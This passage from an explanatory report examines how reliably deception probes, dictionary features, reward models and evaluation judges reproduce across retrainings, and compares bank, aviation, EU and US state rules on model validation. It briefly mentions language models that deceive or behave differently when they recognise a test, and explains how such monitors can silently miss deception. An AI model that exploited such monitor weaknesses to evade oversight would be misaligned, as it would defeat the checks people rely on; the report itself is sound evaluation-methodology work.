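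Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe training variance as roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points that a test of this size implies. The comparison is loose. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between seeds, 4.4 points, is about 2.5 times as large. But three runs give a very imprecise estimate of a standard deviation. Their 95% interval for it runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 16. The finding that training noise exceeded sampling noise is fairly secure for this model, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

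The same uncertainty affects any plan for further runs. To detect a difference Δ between two recipes with 90% probability, at the 5% significance level, each recipe needs about

*n* = 2[(1.96 + 1.28)σ/Δ]²

seeds. With σ = 4.4, that is 11 seeds for their largest effect of 6.3 points and 40 for an effect of 3.2. Put the two ends of the interval for σ into the formula, and the number needed for the larger effect runs from 3 to about 400. A pilot of three seeds can show that noise is a problem, but it is a poor basis for deciding how many more to buy.

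The spread also depends on what the developer measures. The three Qwen models all reasoned in Greek almost every time, and their typical reasoning was 132 to 152 words long, but the share of answers that left out the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. A developer therefore can't show that one claim is stable by repeating the measurement for another.

### What to change between runs

More runs help less when they all share the same arbitrary choices. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 runs for each, on five tasks in vision, language and biology. Their models were small by current standards. Resampling the data caused the most variance. The starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the data order. The search for good training settings,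 which most researchers run only once, caused about as much as the starting weights.

If *V* is the variance of one run's score and ρ is the average correlation between two runs, the average of *k* runs has variance

*V*/*k* + ρ*V*(*k* − 1)/*k*

The second term sets a floor near ρ*V*, as shared errors do when a developer averages reward models. Under the formula Afrin and Shihab use for such panels, *k* correlated runs are equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent runs. With ρ = 0.5, five runs are equivalent to 1.7 independent runs, and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98.

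Bouthillier and colleagues observed almost exactly this ceiling. When they changed only the starting weights, the average of 100 runs was no more precise than the average of two fully independent runs. Changing the data sample, data order and starting weights together took no more computing time, and the average of 100 runs was then as precise as that of 2 to 100 independent runs, depending on the task. Fully independent runs also need a new hyperparameter search each time, which raised the computing time for 100 runs from 21 hours to 1,070.

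For entry 1, the developer should therefore change the seed, the conversations and the prompts together in each retraining. A failure then has several possible causes, but the developer can find the cause afterwards by retraining on the failed run's data with other seeds.

The ranking of sources may not hold for every artefact. Dictionaries trained on identical data can differ in many features, so starting weights probably matter more for entry 2 than they did in these benchmarks.

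### Reporting the best seed

The more probes a developer trains, the lower the best one's measured miss rate is likely to be through luck alone. Suppose that all probes from a recipe truly miss 5.5% of deceptive answers, and that their measured rates on one test set vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. If the measured rates follow a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be 1.54 standard deviations below the true rate, at about 5.0%. The best of 100 will on average be 2.51 standard deviations below, at about 4.7%, so the recipe would appear to meet a 5% limit even though every probe's true miss rate is above it.

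The bias grows quickly over the first few candidates and then slowly. Afrin and Shihab prove that choosing the best of *K* candidates by a noisy score overstates quality by at most √(2*v* log *K*) on average, apart from any constant offset, where *v* bounds the variance of the noise. Going from 10 candidates to 100 raises this limit by only 41%, so a developer who tried just a few seeds can still have much of the bias.

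Retraining the best-scoring combination with new seeds removes some of the luck from its result. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, tested seven combinations of reward functions for training a model in mathematics. The best scored 0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three retrainings of that combination averaged 0.785, with a spread of 0.013, so the original score was only slightly too high. But they had chosen the reward functions using the same 1,319 test questions. Correcting for a choice that happened to suit those questions would take a fresh test set, not just new seeds.

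Preregistration is meant to prevent developers from selecting favorable runs. Before training starts, the developer writes down the number of runs, the seeds, the test set and the rule for passing, and stores the dated plan. The developer should also record how crashed runs will be handled. Without a fixed number of runs, a developer could keep going until five consecutive probes pass. A recipe that fails half the time would produce five consecutive passes after 62 runs on average, and a file that showed only those five would look the same as one from a reliable recipe.

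Kirouane and Petrocheilos show how a plan written in advance can limit what researchers claim. They predicted that choosing training examples for their structure would beat random choice by more than 2 points, but the difference was 0.5. In a later stage, they set a target for how often the model should obey an instruction to reason in English. The rate rose by 9.1 points, which they report as a real gain that missed the target.

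Preregistration does little good if the developer then leaves the bad runs out of the file. A table with one row per seed takes little space and lets a reviewer recalculate the summary statistics. If the developer deploys the best probe, the table should mark its row.

### When only a few runs are affordable

Retraining takes far longer for some artefacts than for others. A developer can save a model's activations once and refit a linear probe on them in seconds or minutes, so 59 retrainings are realistic, and the Gemini researchers trained 100 seeds for each type of probe. Small dictionaries also train quickly. Plascencia trained 20 at once in under ten minutes using the usual small random batches. An exact method that used all the data at every step took 10.2 hours and did no better.

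Large reward models are harder to retrain many times, because each retraining means fine-tuning a whole language model, and a claim about policies requires further training. A developer may be able to afford only three to five runs. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes avoiding the expense of repeatedly training large language models by measuring how much the score varies over the last few checkpoints (saved versions) of one run. This can reveal an unstable score, but the checkpoints share their starting weights and nearly all their training, so comparing them cannot show whether another seed would have produced a different result.

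With so few runs, the worst result is more informative than the average. If *n* runs are independent, the next one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *n* + 1, so it has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of being worse than all the previous runs. After five runs, that chance is one in six. The 45% in the earlier table is a stricter figure, which shows how bad the recipe could be if the developer was lucky with these five.

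Counting passes ignores how far each result is from the limit. If the results follow a bell curve, the 95/95 upper limit for five runs is the mean plus 4.2 standard deviations, according to standard tables. Five probes with miss rates of 3.8%, 3.9%, 4.0%, 4.1% and 4.2% have an upper limit of 4.7%, which supports the 5% claim. Probes with rates of 3.6%, 3.8%, 4.0%, 4.1% and 4.5% also all pass, but their upper limit is 5.4%, so they don't support the claim.

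The bell-curve limit takes 54 fewer runs, but it assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which five runs can't test. Bouthillier and colleagues found that a bell curve described their benchmark scores well. But Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who got two scores near 76 and one at 68.7, suspect that training occasionally collapses. If one run in ten collapsed, five runs would have a 59% chance of including no collapse. A developer who uses the bell-curve limit should therefore report the simple count beside it.

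Earlier training runs can sometimes serve as repetitions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had 15 fine-tuned models from their project, six trained only on reasoning examples and nine then trained on ordinary conversation as well. The first group averaged 73.6 and the second 66.7, a gap that random assignment would rarely produce (*p* = 0.0008). But the training data had also changed during the project. When they compared only models trained on the same version of the data, *p* rose to 0.125 because few valid comparisons remained. A developer who expects to reuse old runs should balance the other differences between them from the start.

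For entry 3, a developer with five retrained reward models could write: "We did five training runs, as planned in advance, each with a new seed and a new sample of preference pairs. Accuracy on the 2,000 test pairs was 95.8%, 96.4%, 96.9%, 97.0% and 97.3%. All five runs exceeded the planned minimum of 95%, so the probability that a run fails to reach it on this test set is below 45%, with 95% confidence." The 45% bound is high, but without it a reader could easily take five passes as proof that the recipe is reliable. The words "on this test set" matter too, because unusually easy pairs would raise all five scores.

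### Which numbers are conventions

The bounds follow from probability theory, but the thresholds that go into them, such as 95% confidence, are choices. Pál and Makai note that the 59 runs behind a 95/95 statement equally support a claim about 98% of outcomes with 70% confidence. The nuclear standard developed in stages, as Mendizábal Sanz recounts. A 1989 American rule required a "high level of probability" without giving a number, a guide from the same year set it at 95%, and regulators began to demand a stated confidence level only after Wilks' method had become popular.

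Machine learning has its own conventions. Bouthillier and colleagues propose calling one method better than another only if it probably wins in a large enough share of paired runs. They used 75% in their simulations and left the final value to the research community. Researchers also chose the cosine of 0.7 at which two features count as a match and the 95% reappearance probability at which a feature counts as stable.

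A developer can base the tolerated failure rate on how the recipe will be used. Suppose it plans to train a new probe for each of the next four releases and rely on the old tests. If each probe has a 5% chance of missing the limit, there is a 19% chance that at least one of the four will miss it. To keep that chance below 5%, each probe's chance of failure must be under about 1.3%, and showing this would take more than 230 consecutive passes. Testing each new probe before its release would take far less work.

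## What do bank regulators and aviation authorities ask of trained models?

Neither US bank regulators nor Europe's aviation regulator requires a model's results to hold across a set number of retrainings. The US banking guidance relies on independent review and on comparing a model's forecasts with what later happened. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closer to a retraining test, because it asks for an analysis of the learning algorithm's stability and mentions random starting weights as one possible source of instability. EASA's text is preliminary guidance for aviation companies and the US guidance is for banks, so AI developers can borrow from either but don't have to follow them.

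### The working parts of model risk management

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, to price securities and to estimate how much they could lose. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explained how to control the risks of using such models in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7. Regulators replaced it in April 2026, but the replacement keeps most of its vocabulary.

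A bank starts with an inventory of every model that is in use, under development or recently retired, recording each model's purpose, inputs, any restrictions on use and review dates. A variation that needs its own review gets its own entry. A developer that followed this rule would list each new deception probe separately. The agencies also wanted banks to review a redeveloped model before using it. Together, these two rules deal with the recipe problem without any retraining experiment, because nobody may rely on the old probe's test results for the new probe.

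The more that depends on a model (its materiality), the more review it needs. Reviewers must provide "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC tied this to incentives, competence and influence. For example, a reviewer has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on the release date, and lacks influence if management can ignore them.

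Reviewers look first at conceptual soundness, the evidence behind the model's design. This includes sensitivity analysis, in which they make small changes to inputs and parameter values and see how much the outputs change. Sensitivity analysis is the closest that SR 11-7 came to retraining. Slightly changing a trained probe's weights shows how much its classifications depend on those exact weights, but it does not show what weights another training run would have produced. Mehrafarin and Konstas's refitted probes had weights that pointed about 34 degrees apart, a much larger difference than sensitivity analysis would introduce, and still classified almost equally well.

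Once a model is in use, the bank monitors it and compares it with a benchmark, such as another model. The agencies warned banks not to be falsely reassured by a close match. The warning also applies to comparisons between reward models trained on the same preferences. The agencies also wanted banks to track overrides, when staff overrule the model. If overrides are frequent, or regularly improve the results, the model probably needs revision. For an evaluation judge, the equivalent measure is how often human readers overturn its verdicts.

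Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what actually happened. Its best-known form, back-testing, uses data from a period not used to build the model. Suppose a bank estimates a daily loss that it should exceed on only 1% of trading days. In a year of 250 trading days, it expects to exceed that loss two or three times. If losses exceed the estimate ten times, the model is almost certainly too optimistic, because a correct model would produce ten or more such days in a year only about 0.03% of the time, assuming the days are independent.

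The agencies did not accept a test on held-out data as a substitute for back-testing. By that standard, entries 1 and 3 of the invented file contain only development results. The probe's 4% and the reward model's 97% come from labelled test sets, and neither was checked against events after release.

Models bought from a vendor need the same review, even though the bank may not see the code. In such cases, the agencies told banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, to obtain the vendor's test results, and to plan for the vendor ending support for the model. An evaluator who uses a hosted judge is in much the same position.

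SR 11-7 also called for documentation "sufficiently detailed so that parties unfamiliar with a model can understand" how it works, what it assumes and where its limits lie. But an outsider can understand a model without being able to repeat its results. The guidance doesn't mention random seeds, retraining or replication, so a bank could follow it without recording seeds. This omission mattered little for many of the models banks used in 2011. A standard credit-scoring model is a logistic regression, which, like a fully trained linear probe, usually comes out the same from any starting weights.

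### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The agencies can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

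SR 11-7 was not formally binding either. But its repeated references to "supervisory expectations" left banks unsure how examiners would treat a departure from it, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). According to the firm's comparison of the two texts, SR 26-2 drops the call to review every model at least once a year and sets no other interval. It also drops the specific duties of boards and the explicit call for contingency plans for vendor models.

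By contrast, the agencies now explain materiality more fully. Materiality depends on a model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, which a bank can sometimes measure by the size of the portfolio affected. As for purpose, the agencies generally treat models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as riskier. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to identify it and watch for changes that would make it material.

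A developer could use the same two factors to decide where to spend its retraining budget. A deception probe that is the only monitor on a released model has high exposure and a safety purpose, so 59 retrainings may be justified. A probe that only suggests which transcripts a person should read first needs far fewer.

The agencies reduced the passage on documentation to two sentences, one stating that "adequate documentation helps to support effective model risk management" and the other giving examples of its uses, such as keeping operations running. They dropped the standard that an outsider should be able to understand the model. There is still no mention of seeds or replication, so a reviewer who wants to repeat a result has even less to cite than in 2011.

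In a new passage, the agencies suggest that reviewers may find "interpretability measures" or benchmarking more practical for models whose theory is hard to evaluate. A bank could therefore cite a dictionary feature as evidence that a model is conceptually sound, but nothing in the guidance would prompt it to check whether the feature recurs in a second dictionary.

### Would a probe count as a model?

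SR 26-2 defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as ordinary spreadsheet calculations, and rule-based software that uses no such theory. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", but keeps other AI models in scope.

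The agencies do not discuss probes, dictionaries, reward models or judges, so the table is an analysis of how their definition would apply if a bank used each artefact, not any regulator's position.

| Artefact | Probable status under SR 26-2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | In scope | It uses a statistical method to estimate a probability and generates no text |
| Dictionary | Unclear | Its feature strengths are numbers, but they become estimates of something only once a person labels the features |
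| Reward model | Arguably in scope | It outputs a score, although developers usually build it from a generative model and use it to train one |
| Judge | Out of scope | It is a generative language model, even when its only output is "harmful" or "harmless" |

The main reason to doubt that the guidance covers a linear probe is the word "complex", since the probe only computes a weighted sum and applies a simple curve. But standard credit-scoring models use the same formula, and the exclusions cover arithmetic and fixed rules, not fitted statistical models. So if a bank ran a deception probe on the activations of its customer-service chatbot, the guidance would probably cover the probe but not the chatbot.

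Judges fall under a different document, *Super Intelligence* (2026), a 4 November bulletin in which the OCC issued a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the agency's new term for AI. The OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, because the April principles already cover the rest. It suggests classifying a system by what could go wrong and how much authority it has, since a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. A judge whose verdict alone can release a language model would rank high on that scale.

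The November framework also creates no enforceable requirements, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the firm's summary, monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. Banks may also adapt the scope and frequency of their reviews to a system's "non-determinism" and to models that a third party updates continuously. These two review provisions match known weaknesses of evaluation judges, which can give different verdicts on the same input and can be updated without notice. But the provisions concern the repeatability of a finished system, and a bank could address them without retraining anything.

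More guidance may follow. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the April changes, the OCC said the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

### Britain, the euro area and Canada

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority asks for more than the US agencies do. In its 2023 supervisory statement SS1/23, it expects a model's development records to be detailed enough for an independent expert to understand the model and replicate its parameter estimates and results. If training involves randomness, it is unclear what counts as replicating an estimate. A bank could record every seed and try to reproduce the weights, though this may fail on different hardware. It could instead show that new seeds give nearly the same results, which is more informative for a safety claim.

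The European Central Bank's guide to internal models covers only the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold. Its 2025 revision added a section on machine learning. Canada's banking supervisor finalised a broader guideline, E-23, in 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. Its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods.

### EASA's objective on stable learning

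In March 2024, EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper sets objectives for companies that want approval for AI that assists people or works alongside them, and suggests how to meet each one. Objective LM-11 is the closest to a retraining test: "the applicant should provide an analysis on the stability of the learning algorithms".

EASA's suggested method starts with changes to the training data, such as replaced examples, added noise or wrong labels. Applicants may also choose to consider other sources of instability, including random starting weights, the optimisation method and the search for training settings. EASA does not specify a number of runs or a limit on how much the results may differ.

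The emphasis on data is reasonable. In the benchmarks of Bouthillier and colleagues, resampling the data caused more variation than changing the starting weights, and the same is probably true of linear probes. But an applicant who varied only the data and kept the same starting weights could miss much of the instability that researchers have found in dictionaries.

EASA has a separate objective, LM-12, for the stability of the finished model. It covers whether small changes in the input, such as sensor noise, alter the model's output across its whole intended range of use. For a deception probe, LM-12 would mean testing the deployed probe on slightly altered conversations, while LM-11 would mean training new probes and comparing them, and either test can succeed when the other fails.

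A third objective, LM-07-SL, covers models trained on labelled examples and requires evidence that the training process is reproducible. Here EASA relies on the standard division of prediction error into bias and variance. If *f*_D is the model trained on data sample *D*, the average squared error at an input *x*, taken over many possible samples, is

error = bias(*x*)² + Var(*f*_D(*x*)) + noise

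Bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions of models trained on different samples. Variance is how much the predictions change from one training sample to another. A model type that is too simple has high bias, while one that is too flexible can have high variance, which makes its training hard to reproduce. EASA suggests estimating both by resampling, such as by leaving out a different part of the data each time. A developer can do this for a probe with little compute, and can also change the seed in each fit.

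The applicant must also decide in advance what counts as stable. Objective LM-02 requires the applicant's plans to include stability metrics with acceptable levels, the method for setting the starting weights, and the training hardware and software. Such a plan serves much of the purpose of preregistration, although EASA lets the applicant choose the acceptable levels.

EASA also asks for a mathematical limit on how much worse a model could perform in service than in development. One classical limit depends on how flexible the model type is:

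gap < √{[*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)] / *N*}

where *N* is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails, and *d* measures flexibility. For a linear probe that reads 4,096 numbers, *d* is 4,097. With 10,000 training answers and δ = 0.05, the formula allows a gap of 81 percentage points, which is useless. Getting it down to five points would take about 15 million training answers. EASA concedes that such limits are often far too loose for large neural networks and suggests using a large test set instead. With 2,000 independent test answers, a standard inequality puts the corresponding limit for any one finished probe at 2.7 points. That gives good support to a claim about the deployed probe, but none to a claim about the next one.

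Some of EASA's rules for reused models would be hard for AI evaluators to meet. If a company moves to a newer version of its training software, the stability objective applies again. A company that buys a finished model may rely on the seller's documentation for that objective, but has to meet it itself if the documentation is inadequate. An evaluator who uses a hosted judge can't meet the objective itself, because only the provider can retrain the judge. EASA also wants applicants to deactivate unneeded functions of a bought model, and nobody knows how to do that reliably for a general-purpose language model.

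None of this is binding yet. EASA states that the concept paper is not definitive guidance, although the agency may refer to it in individual certification projects. Formal rulemaking began in November 2025, when EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, from the trade site Unmanned Airspace, reported a three-month consultation. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the separate areas of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

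### Qualifying the tools that check the software

Aviation has an older rule that suits evaluation judges better than the stability objective does. If a company relies on a software tool to automate or skip a required step in writing or testing onboard aircraft software, and nobody checks the tool's output, the company must first show that the tool is fit for that use. This is called qualifying the tool, and the standard for it is DO-330, published in 2011 and known in Europe as ED-215.

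The evidence a tool needs depends on the harm it could do. DO-330 has five levels, of which level 1 is the strictest. For the most critical aircraft software, a tool that could insert an error, such as a program that writes code, falls at level 1. A testing tool for the same software can only miss an error that is already there, so it falls at level 5, or at level 4 if the company also uses its results to justify skipping some other check.

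By analogy, the judge in entry 4 is a testing tool. It could miss a harmful answer, and if the developer cites its verdicts to justify skipping human review, it belongs in the stricter of the two testing categories. A dictionary feature that replaces other tests for evaluation awareness would belong there too. The reward model in entry 3 resembles a code-writing tool, because its mistakes can pass into the policy. The probe in entry 1 runs as a monitor after release, so an aviation regulator would probably treat it as part of the product and hold it to the product's standards.

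To qualify the judge, the developer would write down which kinds of harm it must detect and in what setting, then test one fixed version against those requirements. If the provider later updated the judge without notice, the qualification would be in doubt. Random variation in the judge's output could also be an obstacle. The 1992 edition of the aviation software standard allowed companies to qualify only deterministic tools, which give the same output for the same input in the same environment, so a judge that samples its words at random would not have qualified.

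Tool qualification covers the version in use, so it does not require retraining. EASA's stability objective covers the process that produced the model. A developer that borrowed both ideas would test the artefact and the process that produced it separately. EASA has only partly connected the two ideas. It asks applicants to qualify the training environment to the extent that they rely on it. For areas of aviation that lack rules on software assurance, it planned to add a link to standards such as DO-330 in a later issue of the concept paper.

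### Where the comparison with banks and aircraft fails

Banks can learn from outcomes because loans default and markets move every day, but a safety case for a frontier model may concern an event that has never happened. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative objective of keeping the yearly probability of an event that kills a thousand people below one in ten million. By the 3/*n* approximation, showing this from outcomes alone would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. A bad probe could therefore stay in use without any outcome ever revealing the fault.

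Less extreme failures are more common but may still be hard to see. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive and the monitor misses 4% of those. People can investigate the answers it flags, but that reveals false alarms, not misses. To find 100 deceptive answers for checking the miss rate, they would have to read about a million randomly chosen answers and recognise every deceptive one. Banks have a milder version of this problem, because they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

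Aviation is a better comparison in this respect, because regulators there also have to rule out catastrophes that are too rare to measure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, apply classical safety engineering to AI and start from the position that testing alone is not enough. Aviation companies add evidence about how they designed and built a system. They can usually say what a component is for and in what conditions it will operate, and EASA's objectives depend on such a description, but nobody can list all the conversations that a general-purpose language model will have. Unlike a landing system, a language model might also behave differently because it has recognised a test, and entry 2 is meant to exclude that possibility.

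SR 11-7 advised banks that lacked outcome data to document the gap, tell senior management and compensate with other controls, such as limits on the model's use. Where outcomes would take years to arrive, the agencies wanted banks to use early-warning measures in the meantime, but not as a replacement for back-testing. For entry 1, the developer could state that its 4% miss rate comes only from staged deception, require a second monitor of a different kind for high-risk uses, and have people read a random sample of unflagged answers every month. If the readers found no deception in a sample of 3,000, that would show, at 95% confidence, only that fewer than one unflagged answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and only if the readers can recognise deception.

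## Do AI laws and developers' safety reports call for replication?

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for reproducible evaluations, but a developer can arguably meet its definition of reproducibility by rerunning the same probe or judge on the same answers. The documentation annexes of the EU's AI Act require records of tests but do not mention repeating them. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors, mainly to check compliance with the law. Developers' public reports are weak evidence of whether they retrain their artefacts, because the EU's regulator receives a much fuller version.

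### How the EU Code defines reproducibility

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models. The Code gives these providers one way to comply, and signing it is voluntary. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety and security chapter concerns only a small number of companies. The chapter's chairs assumed 5 to 15 companies when they drafted it.

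In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise to evaluate their models with "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts. Internal validity means the results are accurate in the test setting, and external validity means they are a fair guide to behaviour outside it. Reproducibility means getting "consistent model evaluation results using the same input data, computational techniques, code" and conditions, so that other people can check the results or improve on them.

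How much this requires for the deception probe in entry 1 depends on what counts as the evaluation. If the stored probe is part of the code, the developer only has to show repeatability, by running the probe again on the saved answers and getting the same flags. If training the probe is part of the evaluation, someone has to train it again. But the recorded seed could count as one of the conditions that stay the same, and the new probe would then be nearly identical to the old one. Under either reading, the developer doesn't have to find out what another seed would produce.

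The Code can be read more strictly, because its recitals call for interpreting its commitments in light of their purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and a result that depends on one lucky random seed serves that purpose badly. However, its examples of how to demonstrate reproducibility are lenient. They include a successful peer review, a repetition by an independent party, the use of public interfaces and tools, and a secure release of data, code and documentation to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The Code joins these examples with "and/or", so a developer could hand over the material without anyone having repeated the result. Public interfaces are also a poor fit for evaluation judges, because a provider can update or retire a hosted judge.

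The Code's definition of internal validity comes closer to calling for retraining. Its examples include "re-running model evaluations multiple times under different conditions and in different environments", including changes to individual parts of the evaluation. A probe or judge that grades answers is such a part, so replacing it with a retrained probe or a second judge would fit this example. Other examples are large samples, measures of statistical power, checks for spurious correlations and reports of how far human annotators agree. A developer that followed all of them would probably notice a probe that responds to answer length. But these are only ways a developer may demonstrate validity, and under the Code, the choice is expected to vary with the risk and the method.

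Evaluation researchers were already using the three terms. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024), fellows at the research organisation RAND, pointed out that no standards existed for the quality of general-purpose AI evaluations, and proposed four criteria, including all three. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collected practices that may promote these criteria. It makes specific suggestions for benchmarks and for human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. Repeating a benchmark under the same conditions is a sensible test when it has a fixed answer key, because no component is trained. When a trained probe or judge does the grading, the same test misses error from the grader's training.

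### The invented file under the Code

The Code does not mention probes or dictionaries by name. The table shows where each entry in the invented file would probably fall.

| Entry | Probable role under the Code | Related duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deception probe | A safety mitigation that monitors outputs | Test whether it works as planned, whether users can get around it and how likely its effectiveness is to change |
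| 2. Dictionary feature | A check that the model did not behave differently because it recognised a test | Use state-of-the-art methods to minimise the risk of deception during evaluations |
| 3. Reward model | Part of a mitigation that trains the model to behave safely | Describe the mitigation, its limitations and how well it withstands attack |
| 4. Judge | The scoring method of an evaluation | Describe how the evaluation was scored and supply samples of the outputs |

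For entry 1, the duty to consider future effectiveness matters most. If the developer plans to train a new probe for each release, retraining would measure the probability that the new probe will be worse than the old one. A developer could also cover this uncertainty in the safety margin that signatories must add when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must reflect the limits of the assessment, including the accuracy of similar past assessments. Entry 1 has a margin of one percentage point, which is too small for a claim about the next probe if refitted probes vary by more than that.

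Before releasing a model, signatories send the AI Office a Model Report. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and explain how the developer ran and scored each evaluation. Read literally, "all results" would cover the 99 probes a developer trained and rejected as well as the one it kept, at least if their results show how reliable the monitor is. A developer could reply that rejected probes reveal nothing about the model it is releasing.

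The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For entry 4, a reviewer would learn almost nothing about the judge's errors from five samples. The judge flagged 0.8% of answers, so the chance of finding at least one flagged answer among five is 1 − 0.992⁵, or about 4%. A reviewer would need about 370 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. The AI Office can request more samples and would need to do so for this entry.

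The Code lets signatories skip parts of the process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. They have to show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on lightweight capability benchmarks and that no known difference would materially increase the risk. This resembles reusing old test results for a new artefact. Similar benchmark scores would not show that the old deception probe works on the new model's activations, or that the two models fail on the same prompts. The Code does call for a margin wide enough to allow for measurement error.

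The rigour requirements also don't apply to the "lighter-touch" evaluations that signatories run throughout a model's development. A developer could therefore use an untested probe to decide that a half-trained model needs no closer look.

Outsiders could repeat some of the four results more easily than others. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning where available. They may provide this access through an ordinary API. That is enough to collect new answers and grade them with another judge, but training a probe or dictionary requires the model's activations. The Code provides for access to activations "as appropriate" for the teams running the full evaluations, along with enough computing power for repeated runs. An outside team with that access could replicate a deception probe by building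 its own.

### Test records under the AI Act

Unlike the voluntary Code, the annexes on technical documentation in the European Union's AI Act are law. *Annex XI*, which covers general-purpose models, requires providers of those with systemic risk to describe their evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. It does not mention repeating an evaluation.

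The European Commission's *Annex IV* has a longer list of documentation requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A provider must document its testing procedures, test data and metrics, the source of its training data and how people labelled it. It must also keep test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. But Annex IV does not mention retraining, random seeds or repeated tests, so one signed report of a single test could meet the requirement for test reports.

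A provision on "pre-determined changes" comes closest to covering a recipe. A provider that plans changes to the system must describe them, explain how the system will continue to comply, and include the relevant test reports. If a hiring tool contains a probe that the provider intends to retrain every month, the retraining would arguably be a pre-determined change. Evidence from several trial retrainings would be a good way to show that the tool will continue to comply.

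None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. Most systems on the market before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Providers must list the official standards they applied or describe what they did instead, so a standard could still introduce a requirement to repeat training without any change to the annex.

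### Three American state laws

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. Its findings present the law as a way to increase transparency, while leaving safety partly to the care that developers take. Under the California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a framework for its most advanced models. The framework describes, among other things, how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. This provision does not set a number of runs that a reviewer could check, but if a standards body adopted a rule on retraining probes, a developer would have to explain how it dealt with that rule.

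New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Neither state requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers in both states can therefore publish a claim based on a probe with no legal duty to have an outside auditor examine it.

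Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act and of the company's internal controls. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, explain each deviation from the Act and recommend improvements. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes.

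An audit can confirm that a developer followed its safety framework without checking the underlying science. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, in the version that preceded the final Act, defines a developer's framework as its documented protocols for managing, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. If a framework requires the developer to test the deception monitor before each release, the auditor can confirm that the test took place and that the miss rate was below 5%. The auditor can also count retrainings if the framework requires ten. But if it requires none, the developer has complied even if a second probe would have had a miss rate of 8%.

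The auditor may still have grounds to look further. The law requires the audit to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and financial auditors are used to repeating a client's procedure instead of relying on the client's account of it. An auditor could rerun the judge on the saved answers for entry 4 and refit the probe for entry 1. It should be able to get the material, since developers must give auditors everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Crowell & Moring describe the audit more broadly than Skadden does, as an examination of risks and mitigations, and on that view repeating an important test would be an obvious step.

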